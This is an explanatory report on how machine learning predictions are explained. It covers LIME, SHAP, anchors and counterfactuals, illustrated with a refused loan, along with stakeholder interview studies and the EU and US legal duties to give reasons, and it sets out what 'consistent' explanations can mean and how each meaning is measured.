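# Consistent and Understandable Explanations of Machine Learning: What Stakeholders Ask For and What Can Be Delivered

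## What an explanation of a machine learning prediction is

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. Given the details of a new case, it makes a prediction, for instance that a scan shows a tumour or that a borrower will fall behind on a loan. An explanation of the prediction is a readable account of why the model made it. Many models need one because nobody can follow their arithmetic. A large neural network, for example, may combine millions of numbers to make a single prediction.

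The stakeholders in a machine learning system are its developers, its professional users, the people its predictions are about, auditors and regulators. They repeatedly ask for explanations that are consistent and that people can understand. "Consistent" has several meanings, all of which involve reasons remaining stable. Whether a method can meet these demands depends on what it computes.

This report uses a refused loan as its example throughout. A lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default as a number between 0 and 1, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 0.50. One applicant earns £30,000 a year and owes £20,000. The model estimates a risk of 0.70, so the lender refuses the loan. Income and debt are the model's features, the information it takes as input. Real credit models use many more features but work in the same way. *Conditional Weight of Evidence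 for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes one that also declines every application whose estimated risk exceeds a cutoff.

### Local or global, post-hoc or interpretable

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a loan. An applicant who was refused wants to know about that one decision. A bank executive cares more about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors, and needs a global explanation such as "risk rises with debt, and rises faster at low incomes".

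Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, so the model is its own explanation. One example is the traditional credit scorecard, which assigns a fixed number of points to each characteristic of the applicant and bases the decision on the total. This simplicity limits what the scorecard can represent. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a borrower who uses 85 per cent of the available credit gets the same value for that characteristic with a clean fifteen-year record as with a two-year record and recent missed payments. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, can let the effect of heavy borrowing vary with the rest of the record. But nobody can read several hundred trees at once. For such models, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training.

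There is no fixed standard for what counts as simple enough. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability depends on the domain and has no single definition, though for tabular data a small number of terms is often a useful measure. Belle and Papantonis (2020) note in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that a set of rules is no longer fully transparent once it is too long for a person to work through. A decision tree can give a global or a local explanation, depending on its size and depth. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) observe in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that a reader can understand all of a small tree, which gives a global explanation. If the tree is large but not too deep, the reader can still follow the path a given applicant takes through it,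 which gives a local explanation.

### What the refused applicant might read

Local explanations come in five common forms. For the refused loan they might run like this:

| Form | Text for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | The average risk is 0.30. Your income adds 0.15 and your debt adds 0.25, which makes 0.70. |
| Rule | We refuse nearly everyone who earns less than £45,000 and owes more than £12,000. |
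| Similar case | We also refused an earlier applicant who earned £31,000 and owed £19,000. |
| Counterfactual | If you had earned £45,000, we would have offered you the loan. |
| Paragraph of words | Your debt is high for your income, and borrowers in that position often fall behind. |

The similar case is a simple form of explanation, in which a method finds a past application close to the applicant's and shows it. Arya and colleagues recommend this form for a loan officer who wants to check a recommendation against precedent. But *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives resemblance to "Person B" as an example of a reason that may help an engineer but has little or no value for the person refused a loan.

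Explanations in words are the most varied of the five forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers free-text reasons, highlighted passages of the input, and step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A separate program can write the explanation, or a language model can explain its own answer, which is called a self-explanation. The remaining forms are based on specific calculations.

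### Feature scores from LIME

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. LIME therefore fits a simple model to the complicated one's predictions in that neighbourhood, and it needs no access to the inside of the complicated model. For data in tables, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the standard procedure:

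1. LIME cuts the range of each feature into four bins that hold a quarter of the training data each. Suppose that the applicant's income falls in the lowest quarter, below £45,000, and the debt in the highest, above £12,000.
2. It invents a large number of applicants. For each feature it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from within it.
3. It runs the model on every invented applicant and records the risk.
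4. It reduces each invented applicant to ones and zeros: 1 for a feature in the same bin as the real applicant's, 0 for a feature in any other bin.
5. It weights each invented applicant by closeness to the real one. The weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features in a different bin and ν, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood.
6. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of the formula are the scores.

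The result refers to ranges as well as features, as in "an income below £45,000 raises the risk by so much". The user usually sees only the few largest scores.

The weak point is step 5. In the textbook chapter *LIME* (2025), Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem, because nobody has a good way to find the right width. The Python version sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With that width, the formula above gives an invented applicant who differs from the real one in every feature about 41 per cent as much weight as one who differs in none, so the neighbourhood is very wide. Molnar also shows a model with a single feature for which three widths produce three different lines, so changing the width alone can reverse the explanation.

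### Feature scores from SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which scores features using Shapley values from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

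Imagine that someone who has to guess the model's output learns the applicant's features one at a time. Knowing nothing, they guess the average risk, 0.30. With the income known the average becomes 0.40, with the debt known 0.50, and with both known it is the model's actual output, 0.70. How much did income contribute? If it comes first it moves the guess from 0.30 to 0.40, a step of 0.10. If it comes second it moves the guess from 0.50 to 0.70, a step of 0.20. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

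$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here F is the set of all features, i is the feature to score, S is any group of the other features, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two features it is always one half, so the scores are

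- income: ½ (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.15
- debt: ½ (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.25

The scores add up to 0.40, the difference between the baseline of 0.30 and the prediction of 0.70. This is the additive property, which means that the baseline plus the scores equals the prediction. It holds for every model and every case as long as the method computes the scores exactly. Anyone who has the baseline and all the scores can therefore add them to get the prediction, without using the model.

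Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others. The first is that a missing feature scores zero. The second, which they call "consistency" in their own sense of the word, compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its score must not be lower in the second.

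A toy version of the lender's model makes it possible to check the scores against a known answer. Suppose the model uses only whether income is in the lowest quarter and whether debt is in the highest quarter, and that income and debt are unrelated among the lender's applicants. The four averages then determine all of the model's predictions. It gives a risk of 0.70 to people with low income and high debt, 0.43 to those with high debt alone, 0.30 to those with low income alone, and 0.21 to everyone else.

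The scores correctly measure distance from an average, but they don't measure the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed. An applicant who reads that income added 0.15 could therefore wrongly conclude that a better income would have lowered the risk only to 0.55, which is still a refusal. A better income would have lowered it to 0.43, and the lender would have approved the application.

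LIME has no additive guarantee. On the same toy model, with its default width and a very large sample, it gives income a score of 0.15 and debt 0.28, and its linear formula puts the applicant's risk at 0.62, while the model puts it at 0.70. The shortfall arises because low income and high debt together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a linear formula cannot reproduce. Checks on simple models are useful because a method that fails on a model people understand is hard to trust on one they don't. Garreau and von Luxburg ran such checks by mathematical proof. For linear models, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features the model ignores get zero. For tree-based models, they found artefacts that can mislead.

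SHAP doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood, but it requires two other choices. One is the comparison group, which can change the leading reason for a decision even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. When they used only those with similar payment histories, whose average use of credit was 27 per cent, revolving credit contributed most. Both groups are defensible, and the official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on credit decisions, allow more than one comparison.

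The other choice is how to fill in the features that are not yet known when computing v(S). Suppose a model uses only debt, and people on low incomes tend to owe more. If the method fills in the unknown debt from people with the applicant's income, then learning that the income is low raises the expected risk, and income gets a nonzero score although the model never uses it. If the method fills in the debt from all applicants regardless of income, income scores zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither option is right in general. The choice depends on the purpose, and a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the second option.

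### Rules: anchors

Scores don't show which other applicants they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this by explaining a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that the case satisfies and under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction. An anchor's precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that receive that prediction, and the usual minimum is 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. Among rules that are precise enough, the method searches for one with wide coverage.

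It starts with an empty rule. At each step it tries adding each available condition separately, draws sample cases that satisfy each candidate rule, runs the model on them, and keeps the candidate with the highest precision. It stops once there is enough evidence that the precision has reached the minimum. In the toy model the empty rule has a precision of 6 per cent, because the lender refuses one applicant in sixteen. "Debt above £12,000" raises it to 25 per cent. Adding "income below £45,000" raises it to 100 per cent, and the search ends with a rule that covers 6 per cent of applicants.

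Ribeiro and colleagues also applied the method to a model of 400 boosted trees trained on data from the lending site Lending Club. In one anchor, a FICO score (a standard US credit score) of 649 or less gives the prediction "bad loan". For a borrower with a mid-range score, the rule also had to include the loan size. Applicants who don't meet a rule's conditions learn nothing from it, and at a precision of 0.95, up to one in twenty of those who do may get a different prediction.

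### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation leaves the model's reasoning aside and describes a similar case with a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the form for people subject to automated decisions, and their opening illustration is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that would have gone through at £45,000. Ideally the alternative case is the closest one that gets the desired result. To find it, a search procedure holds the model fixed and varies the applicant's data, looking for values x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

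$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the target y′, and the second measures how far the altered data are from the real data x. The procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the population. This favours answers that alter only one or two features, and such answers are easier to communicate.

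Which counterfactual is closest depends on that distance. If the typical spread is £15,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, raising the applicant's income to £45,000 is a change of 1.0 and cutting the debt to £12,000 is a change of 1.6, so the method reports the income change. But the applicant may well find it easier to pay off £8,000 of debt than to raise their income by half. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the nearest one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the search is heuristic in practice and may stop at a case further away than the nearest.

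Counterfactuals can still reveal that a model's predictions depend on an attribute such as race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. For Black students with below-average predictions, the changes needed to reach the average included changing their race to white. Race was not among the changes for the other students.

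### Faithfulness and understandability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Understandability is how well the intended reader can grasp the explanation and use it correctly. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

Rudin gives an example of an explanation that is clear but false. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could match most of the predictions with a rule that uses race. Anyone could understand that rule, but it would be a wrong description of what the first model computes. A printout of all 941 weights in the small law-student network would have the opposite problem. It would describe the model completely and exactly, but no student could learn anything from it.

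Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Neither users' approval nor their improved performance is therefore evidence of faithfulness. The same caution applies to a program trained on explanations that people wrote, because it learns what a good reason sounds like. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom.

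They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, which depends on the model and the kind of case. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation of a complex model does not match the model. Models that their makers call interpretable have to pass the same tests, since the label is only a claim until someone checks it. People who could judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation, so faithfulness has to be tested on the model, while tests on readers are needed to establish whether the explanation is understandable.

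## What stakeholders ask for

Most of the evidence on what people want from explanations comes from interviews with professionals such as clinicians, developers and bank staff. It covers patients and loan applicants mainly through what these professionals suppose they need. The law is clearer about what a refused applicant can ask for.

The professionals ask directly for explanations they can understand and use. The demand for consistency comes mostly from researchers and, in one court case, from an expert the court appointed.

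### Clinicians

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, about hypothetical tools. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought at risk of one. The emergency clinicians imagined a triage model that placed a seemingly well patient in a high-risk category.

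The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. Four of them asked for the variables behind a prediction. Many wanted to know how certain the model's predictions were, partly because they already deal with too many alarms. They did not expect perfect predictions and would accept a model if they knew where and why it fell short.

From the interviews, Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three criteria for a good explanation:

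- Domain-appropriate representation: the explanation suits the task and leaves out what doesn't help. Age may matter to the model, but there is no point in highlighting it if the follow-up is the same at every age.
- Potential actionability: the explanation helps the clinician decide what to do next, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test.
- Consistency: a changed prediction visibly changes the explanation, and only clinically relevant differences may change it.

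If a patient's estimated risk jumps from low to high but the explanation stays the same, the clinician cannot tell what happened. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore want explanations to be "injective", which here means that different predictions never share an explanation. Under the same criterion, the explanation should not change if engineers rebuild the model with a slightly different design while the patient's condition stays the same.

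These two requirements can conflict. When a rebuilt model gives the same patient a different prediction, the explanation must change to reflect the new prediction, but it must also stay the same because the patient has not changed. An explanation method can satisfy both requirements only if the model's predictions are stable.

The clinicians' remarks directly support actionability, but not consistency. The emergency clinicians wanted risk scores to help them direct staff and equipment to the right patients. None of the published interview questions or quotations is about whether explanations should be stable. Tonekaboni and colleagues infer the consistency criterion from what trust and reliable action would require, and cite technical studies in which common explanation methods lacked consistency. The clinicians did say that they would keep using a tool if it was repeatedly right about their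 own patients, but that concerns predictions rather than explanations. The sample was also unusual, because most of the ten clinicians already knew about machine learning research in medicine or took part in it.

### A catalogue of needs

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, compiled a broader list of needs from published research. It has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, and seven more concrete objectives. Applied to the refused loan, the objectives might look like this:

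| Objective | Example |
|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | A developer finds out why the model refuses people who would have repaid |
| Comply with standards or regulations | A compliance officer checks that the model does not discriminate |
| Decide how to act on the output | A loan officer decides whether to follow the model |
| Justify an action | The loan officer tells the applicant why the lender refused |
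| Understand how one's data is used | The applicant learns which records the lender consulted |
| Learn about the domain | An analyst learns what tends to precede a default |
| Contest a decision | The applicant or a lawyer argues that the refusal was wrong |

To reach these objectives, people carry out five kinds of task. They judge whether a prediction is reliable, look for mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, find out what information the model uses, see how much each factor matters, and learn the model's strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. For example, the loan officer deciding whether to follow the model and the applicant who wants to contest the refusal both need to know whether the prediction was reliable.

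Earlier lists of stakeholders' needs usually assigned each need to a job title or a level of expertise. Suresh and colleagues separate what people know from what they need, because people in many roles can have the same need. A loan officer who knows the local employers, for example, may help debug a model by noticing an error that its developers would miss. Judges and activists may want to contest decisions about other people. Suresh and colleagues also argue that an explanation of a loan decision should cover the model, its data and the social background, such as the history of redlining, in which US lenders denied credit to whole neighbourhoods.

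Some of the seven objectives and five tasks seem to depend on consistent explanations, though consistency is not itself on either list. For example, an applicant can hardly contest a refusal using reasons that would change if the lender ran the explanation method again.

### Developers and professional users

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop with 33 participants, of whom 15 worked in machine learning development, nine in policy, six in law and three in design. It starts from the premise that organisations were using explanation methods to help developers debug models rather than to inform people outside the organisation.

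The participants wanted readers to be able to adjust an explanation's level of detail. For example, a clinician could tell a patient the main point and give the statistics only if the patient asked. The participants also discussed a program that screens apartment rental applications. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected. One participant suggested simpler models, with explanations that applicants could act on. However, no one took part as a rejected applicant, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that finding out how rejected applicants respond will probably require working with them directly.

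Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. From the interviews they produced a "Stakeholder Playbook", a guide for developers to what people in different roles want explained. Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, though the researchers had expected all 18 to want better explanations than they usually got.

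That proportion is approximate. In the detailed results, three people explicitly wanted to know how the AI works, and four did not care or did not need to know. One of those four also said that knowing more would have helped in the past, so the answer depended on how the interviewer asked the question.

Many of the professionals preferred to investigate the system themselves. They wanted to change an input and watch what the system did, learn what data it had been trained on, and know how it fails. Several wanted to talk to the people who had built it. One found it most useful to sit next to a developer and ask "a lot of dumb questions". A list of feature scores for one prediction offers little of this. The interviewees also spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs, so some of the demands in the Playbook are second-hand.

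### Finance and language processing in recent interviews

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. They asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt the system.

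One interviewee showed SHAP plots to a business team that could not follow them because it was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a simple formula. The interviewee had to translate the plots by hand, sorting the features' effects into "linear", "inverse" and "complex". Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words, and a third stressed that someone must keep checking such output manually. These professionals reported what they found necessary, but nobody tested whether their readers understood the resulting explanations correctly.

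Regulators seem to create much of the demand for explanations in finance. A consultant who certifies AI systems said a system without explanations would not get approval. An interviewee in a market with weaker regulation said people rarely asked how a model works. Most of the interviewees worked in Europe, where the rules are strict, so the interviews may overstate how much finance professionals elsewhere care about explanations.

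In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining systems that process text. These specialists wanted explanations that are faithful to the model and easy to understand. Eleven said their current methods, most often SHAP and LIME, were not sufficient for their goals. Some found it hard to compare explanations from different methods, and some did not know what new regulations such as the EU's AI Act required of them. Even in this group, only seven had treated explanation as a main requirement in their projects, while five had treated it as an extra feature and three as neither.

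### Why asking people can mislead

People tend to say yes when offered an explanation because accepting it seems to have no drawbacks. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier research. The drawbacks become apparent only later, when explanations take up attention and can confuse or stress the reader. Open questions avoid suggesting an explanation, but people then have to imagine what they would have wanted, which leads to hypothetical bias.

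Clinicians who said in interviews that they wanted explanations may have done so only because they saw no reason to say no. Tonekaboni and colleagues, for example, asked whether it would be helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced a prediction. Hoffman and colleagues asked their interviewees whether they wanted to know more about how AI systems work in order to use them better. That question is also easy to say yes to, so the refusals are more informative than the acceptances.

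Researchers have tried several ways to find out when users of ordinary software need explanations. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) surveyed users about needs that had arisen while they were using real programs. Deters and colleagues had 66 people recall moments of uncertainty in programs they had recently used and describe what they did at the time. From the answers they compiled 17 kinds of behaviour, such as repeated input errors, that a program could detect as signs that the user needs an explanation. In an earlier study, Deters and other colleagues made explanations available at every point in a program and recorded which ones people opened. This method shows which explanations people want when reading them takes effort, but someone has to write them all beforehand.

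Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, tested a method that developers can use before a program exists. Thirteen employees of the German company Avacon Netz read step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two programs and noted where they would need an explanation. Each person read 143 steps, and 165 of the 1,859 readings, about one in eleven, led to a note. The employees were far from wanting everything explained, though the method may miss some needs because writing a note takes effort.

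The notes contained 153 explanation needs. Of these, 105 concerned the company's recently introduced program for designing electrical grids, and 48 concerned Microsoft Teams, which the employees used every day. Familiarity may therefore reduce the need for explanations, although the programs also differ in other ways.

The method used to ask stakeholders also affects which needs are found. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, report from an earlier industrial study that interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys produced more needs in total but with more duplicates. Developers then have to turn each need into a requirement they can build and test. Obaidi and colleagues argue that the requirement must state who needs the explanation, in what situation, in what form and detail, and how to verify that the system provides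 it. A request for "consistent and understandable explanations" specifies almost none of this.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, notes that a credit score can itself count as such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that it does when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract.

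In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

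An Austrian court then asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check this information. This was in effect a demand for consistency across cases, because she could use other people's scores to check whether the agency used the formula it described.

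The Court of Justice started from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it. For that, they need to understand the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it used them. A company cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its calculations.

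The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In the loan example, the lender might say, "If you had earned £45,000, we would have offered you the loan", though a national court would have to decide whether that was sufficient.

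The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful as well as clear. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the favourable score in the agency's letter, the agency has to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. Under the judgment, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. An applicant may therefore receive only a short explanation, while a judge sees the formula and the other scores needed to check it.

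### The duty to give reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. This adverse action notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

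The refused applicant might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", two reasons from the regulation's sample form. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have led to approval. A US notice can therefore give less information than the explanation the Court of Justice described. The lender's choice of comparison group can also affect which reasons count as principal, as it did for the applicant whom Sudjianto and Burakov simulated.

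In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, stated in a circular that lenders cannot use as an excuse that their algorithm is too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the statute itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's right is limited to decisions without human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a member of staff makes the final choice. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental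 rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so its main use in lending would be for refusals in which a loan officer took part.

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Credit scoring is in the first group. Article 86 applies only to systems that are high-risk under the Act but is not one of the postponed duties, so it is unclear how far a refused applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

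Under all three laws, an explanation has to give the person real information about the decision. None of them expressly requires that other applicants also be refused if the same reasons apply to them.

### Where the demands conflict

Some conflicts arise within a single profession. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed saw value in being shown similar past cases when a model helps with a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or an emergency department, where they have no time to study them. A hospital that used one form of explanation in every department would serve some of its staff badly.

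Applicants want to know what they can change, while a lender wants its model to keep predicting well. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop pointed out that these aims can conflict once people act on explanations. In their example, a patient whose risk score is high because of weight loses weight, and the score falls. But the patient still has high blood pressure, which the model does not measure. If many patients do the same, the model becomes less accurate. A borrower could similarly improve one number on an application without becoming more likely to repay. Bhatt and colleagues add that if people can game a model by changing certain attributes, those attributes may not be good grounds for the decision.

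Developers want to improve their models, while professional users rely on what they have learned about the current version. One workshop participant warned that an update can make people and the model perform worse together, even when the model itself becomes more accurate, because it no longer behaves as its users expect.

Auditors need enough detail to reconstruct a decision, while applicants need a reason short enough to understand. One finance professional in the study by Evite and colleagues described telling the customer something like "no, because your balance is too low" and giving more technical explanations to auditors and developers who trace the decision back through the system. Similarly, the Austrian expert asked what someone would need to verify the score, while the Court of Justice asked what the customer would need to respond to it.

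Giving each reader a different version may not solve the problem, because shortening an explanation can make it inconsistent. In the toy model of the lender, debt has the largest SHAP score for the refused applicant, so a lender that wanted to give just one reason might write "your debt is above £12,000". That is true and easy to understand, but an auditor who compared the files would find that three out of four applicants with debts above £12,000 got their loans, because their incomes were high enough. Adding the refused applicant's low income makes the explanation consistent in this two-feature model. In a real credit model, a reason that holds for every applicant it describes may need many more conditions, and each one makes it harder to read.

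## What "consistent" can mean, and how it is measured

People who call explanations inconsistent may be making quite different complaints. At least six could arise over a refused loan:

| Missing property | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Consistency across cases | "You gave another applicant the same reason, but she got the loan." |
| Sufficiency | "Your reason also describes my neighbour, but he got the loan." |
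| Stability under small input changes | "My brother's figures and risk are almost the same as mine, but his letter gives a different reason." |
| Stability across repeated runs | "I asked twice about one application and got two different reasons." |
| Agreement between methods | "Your software puts my debt first, but the auditor's software puts my income first." |
| Stability under retraining | "You rebuilt the model and refused me again, but for a different reason." |

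Researchers have used the word "consistency" for most of these. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 361 papers on explanation methods and sorted the ways of evaluating them under twelve properties. It uses "consistency" when identical inputs get identical explanations, and "continuity" when similar inputs get similar ones. It treats agreement between methods as a sign of plausibility. None of the twelve definitions directly covers the first complaint in the table, which Dasgupta and colleagues measure.

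### Repeated runs and retrained models

LIME and the anchors method both draw random sample cases, so a second run on the same applicant can produce a different explanation. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) shows five rule-based explanations of one case that differ even though the data stayed the same. A lender can make the output repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws. But the reason in the letter still depends on an arbitrary number, because another seed might have put income first instead of debt. A lender learns more by running the method with many seeds and counting how often the leading reason changes.

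For consistency across retrained models, Nauta and colleagues describe implementation invariance, the property that two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations. Researchers can test something close to this by training a model several times from different random starting points and comparing the explanations. One measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of features that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one explanation lists income and debt, and another lists debt and length of employment, the similarity is one third. The same calculation can compare explanations from two methods applied to one model.

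Two models can reach the same decisions in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Low similarity between explanations after retraining therefore does not prove that the explanation method is at fault.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how far an explanation can move when the input barely changes. For a case x, they search the surrounding neighbourhood for the case x′ with the largest value of this ratio:

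$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here e(x) is the list of feature scores for x, and ε is the size of the neighbourhood, 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose another applicant has the same estimated risk of 0.70 and is 0.1 away from the refused applicant after the features are rescaled. The refused applicant's scores are 0.15 for income and 0.25 for debt, and the other applicant's are 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt. The lists are 0.14 apart, so the ratio is 0.14/0.1 = 1.4. The two letters would give different main reasons for the same risk.

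No particular value of the ratio is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. On a synthetic dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In an image test, a tiny change to a picture lowered a network's confidence that it showed a bull mastiff from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked remarkably different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods that use the model's gradients. The searches for unstable explanations were short, with 40 queries per case for LIME and SHAP, so they may have missed worse examples.

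A jump in the explanation is a fault only if the prediction has stayed about the same. In the toy model, when the income of an applicant with high debt rises from just below £45,000 to just above it, the predicted risk falls from 0.70 to 0.43, and the SHAP score for income correctly falls from 0.15 to −0.05. Nauta and colleagues therefore pass on the advice to check the model's output before comparing explanations.

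How an explanation should behave is less clear when the model itself is erratic. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs wants to see every influence on the prediction, including accidental ones. Someone who wants to learn what generally leads to default needs the factors that matter across similar cases, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

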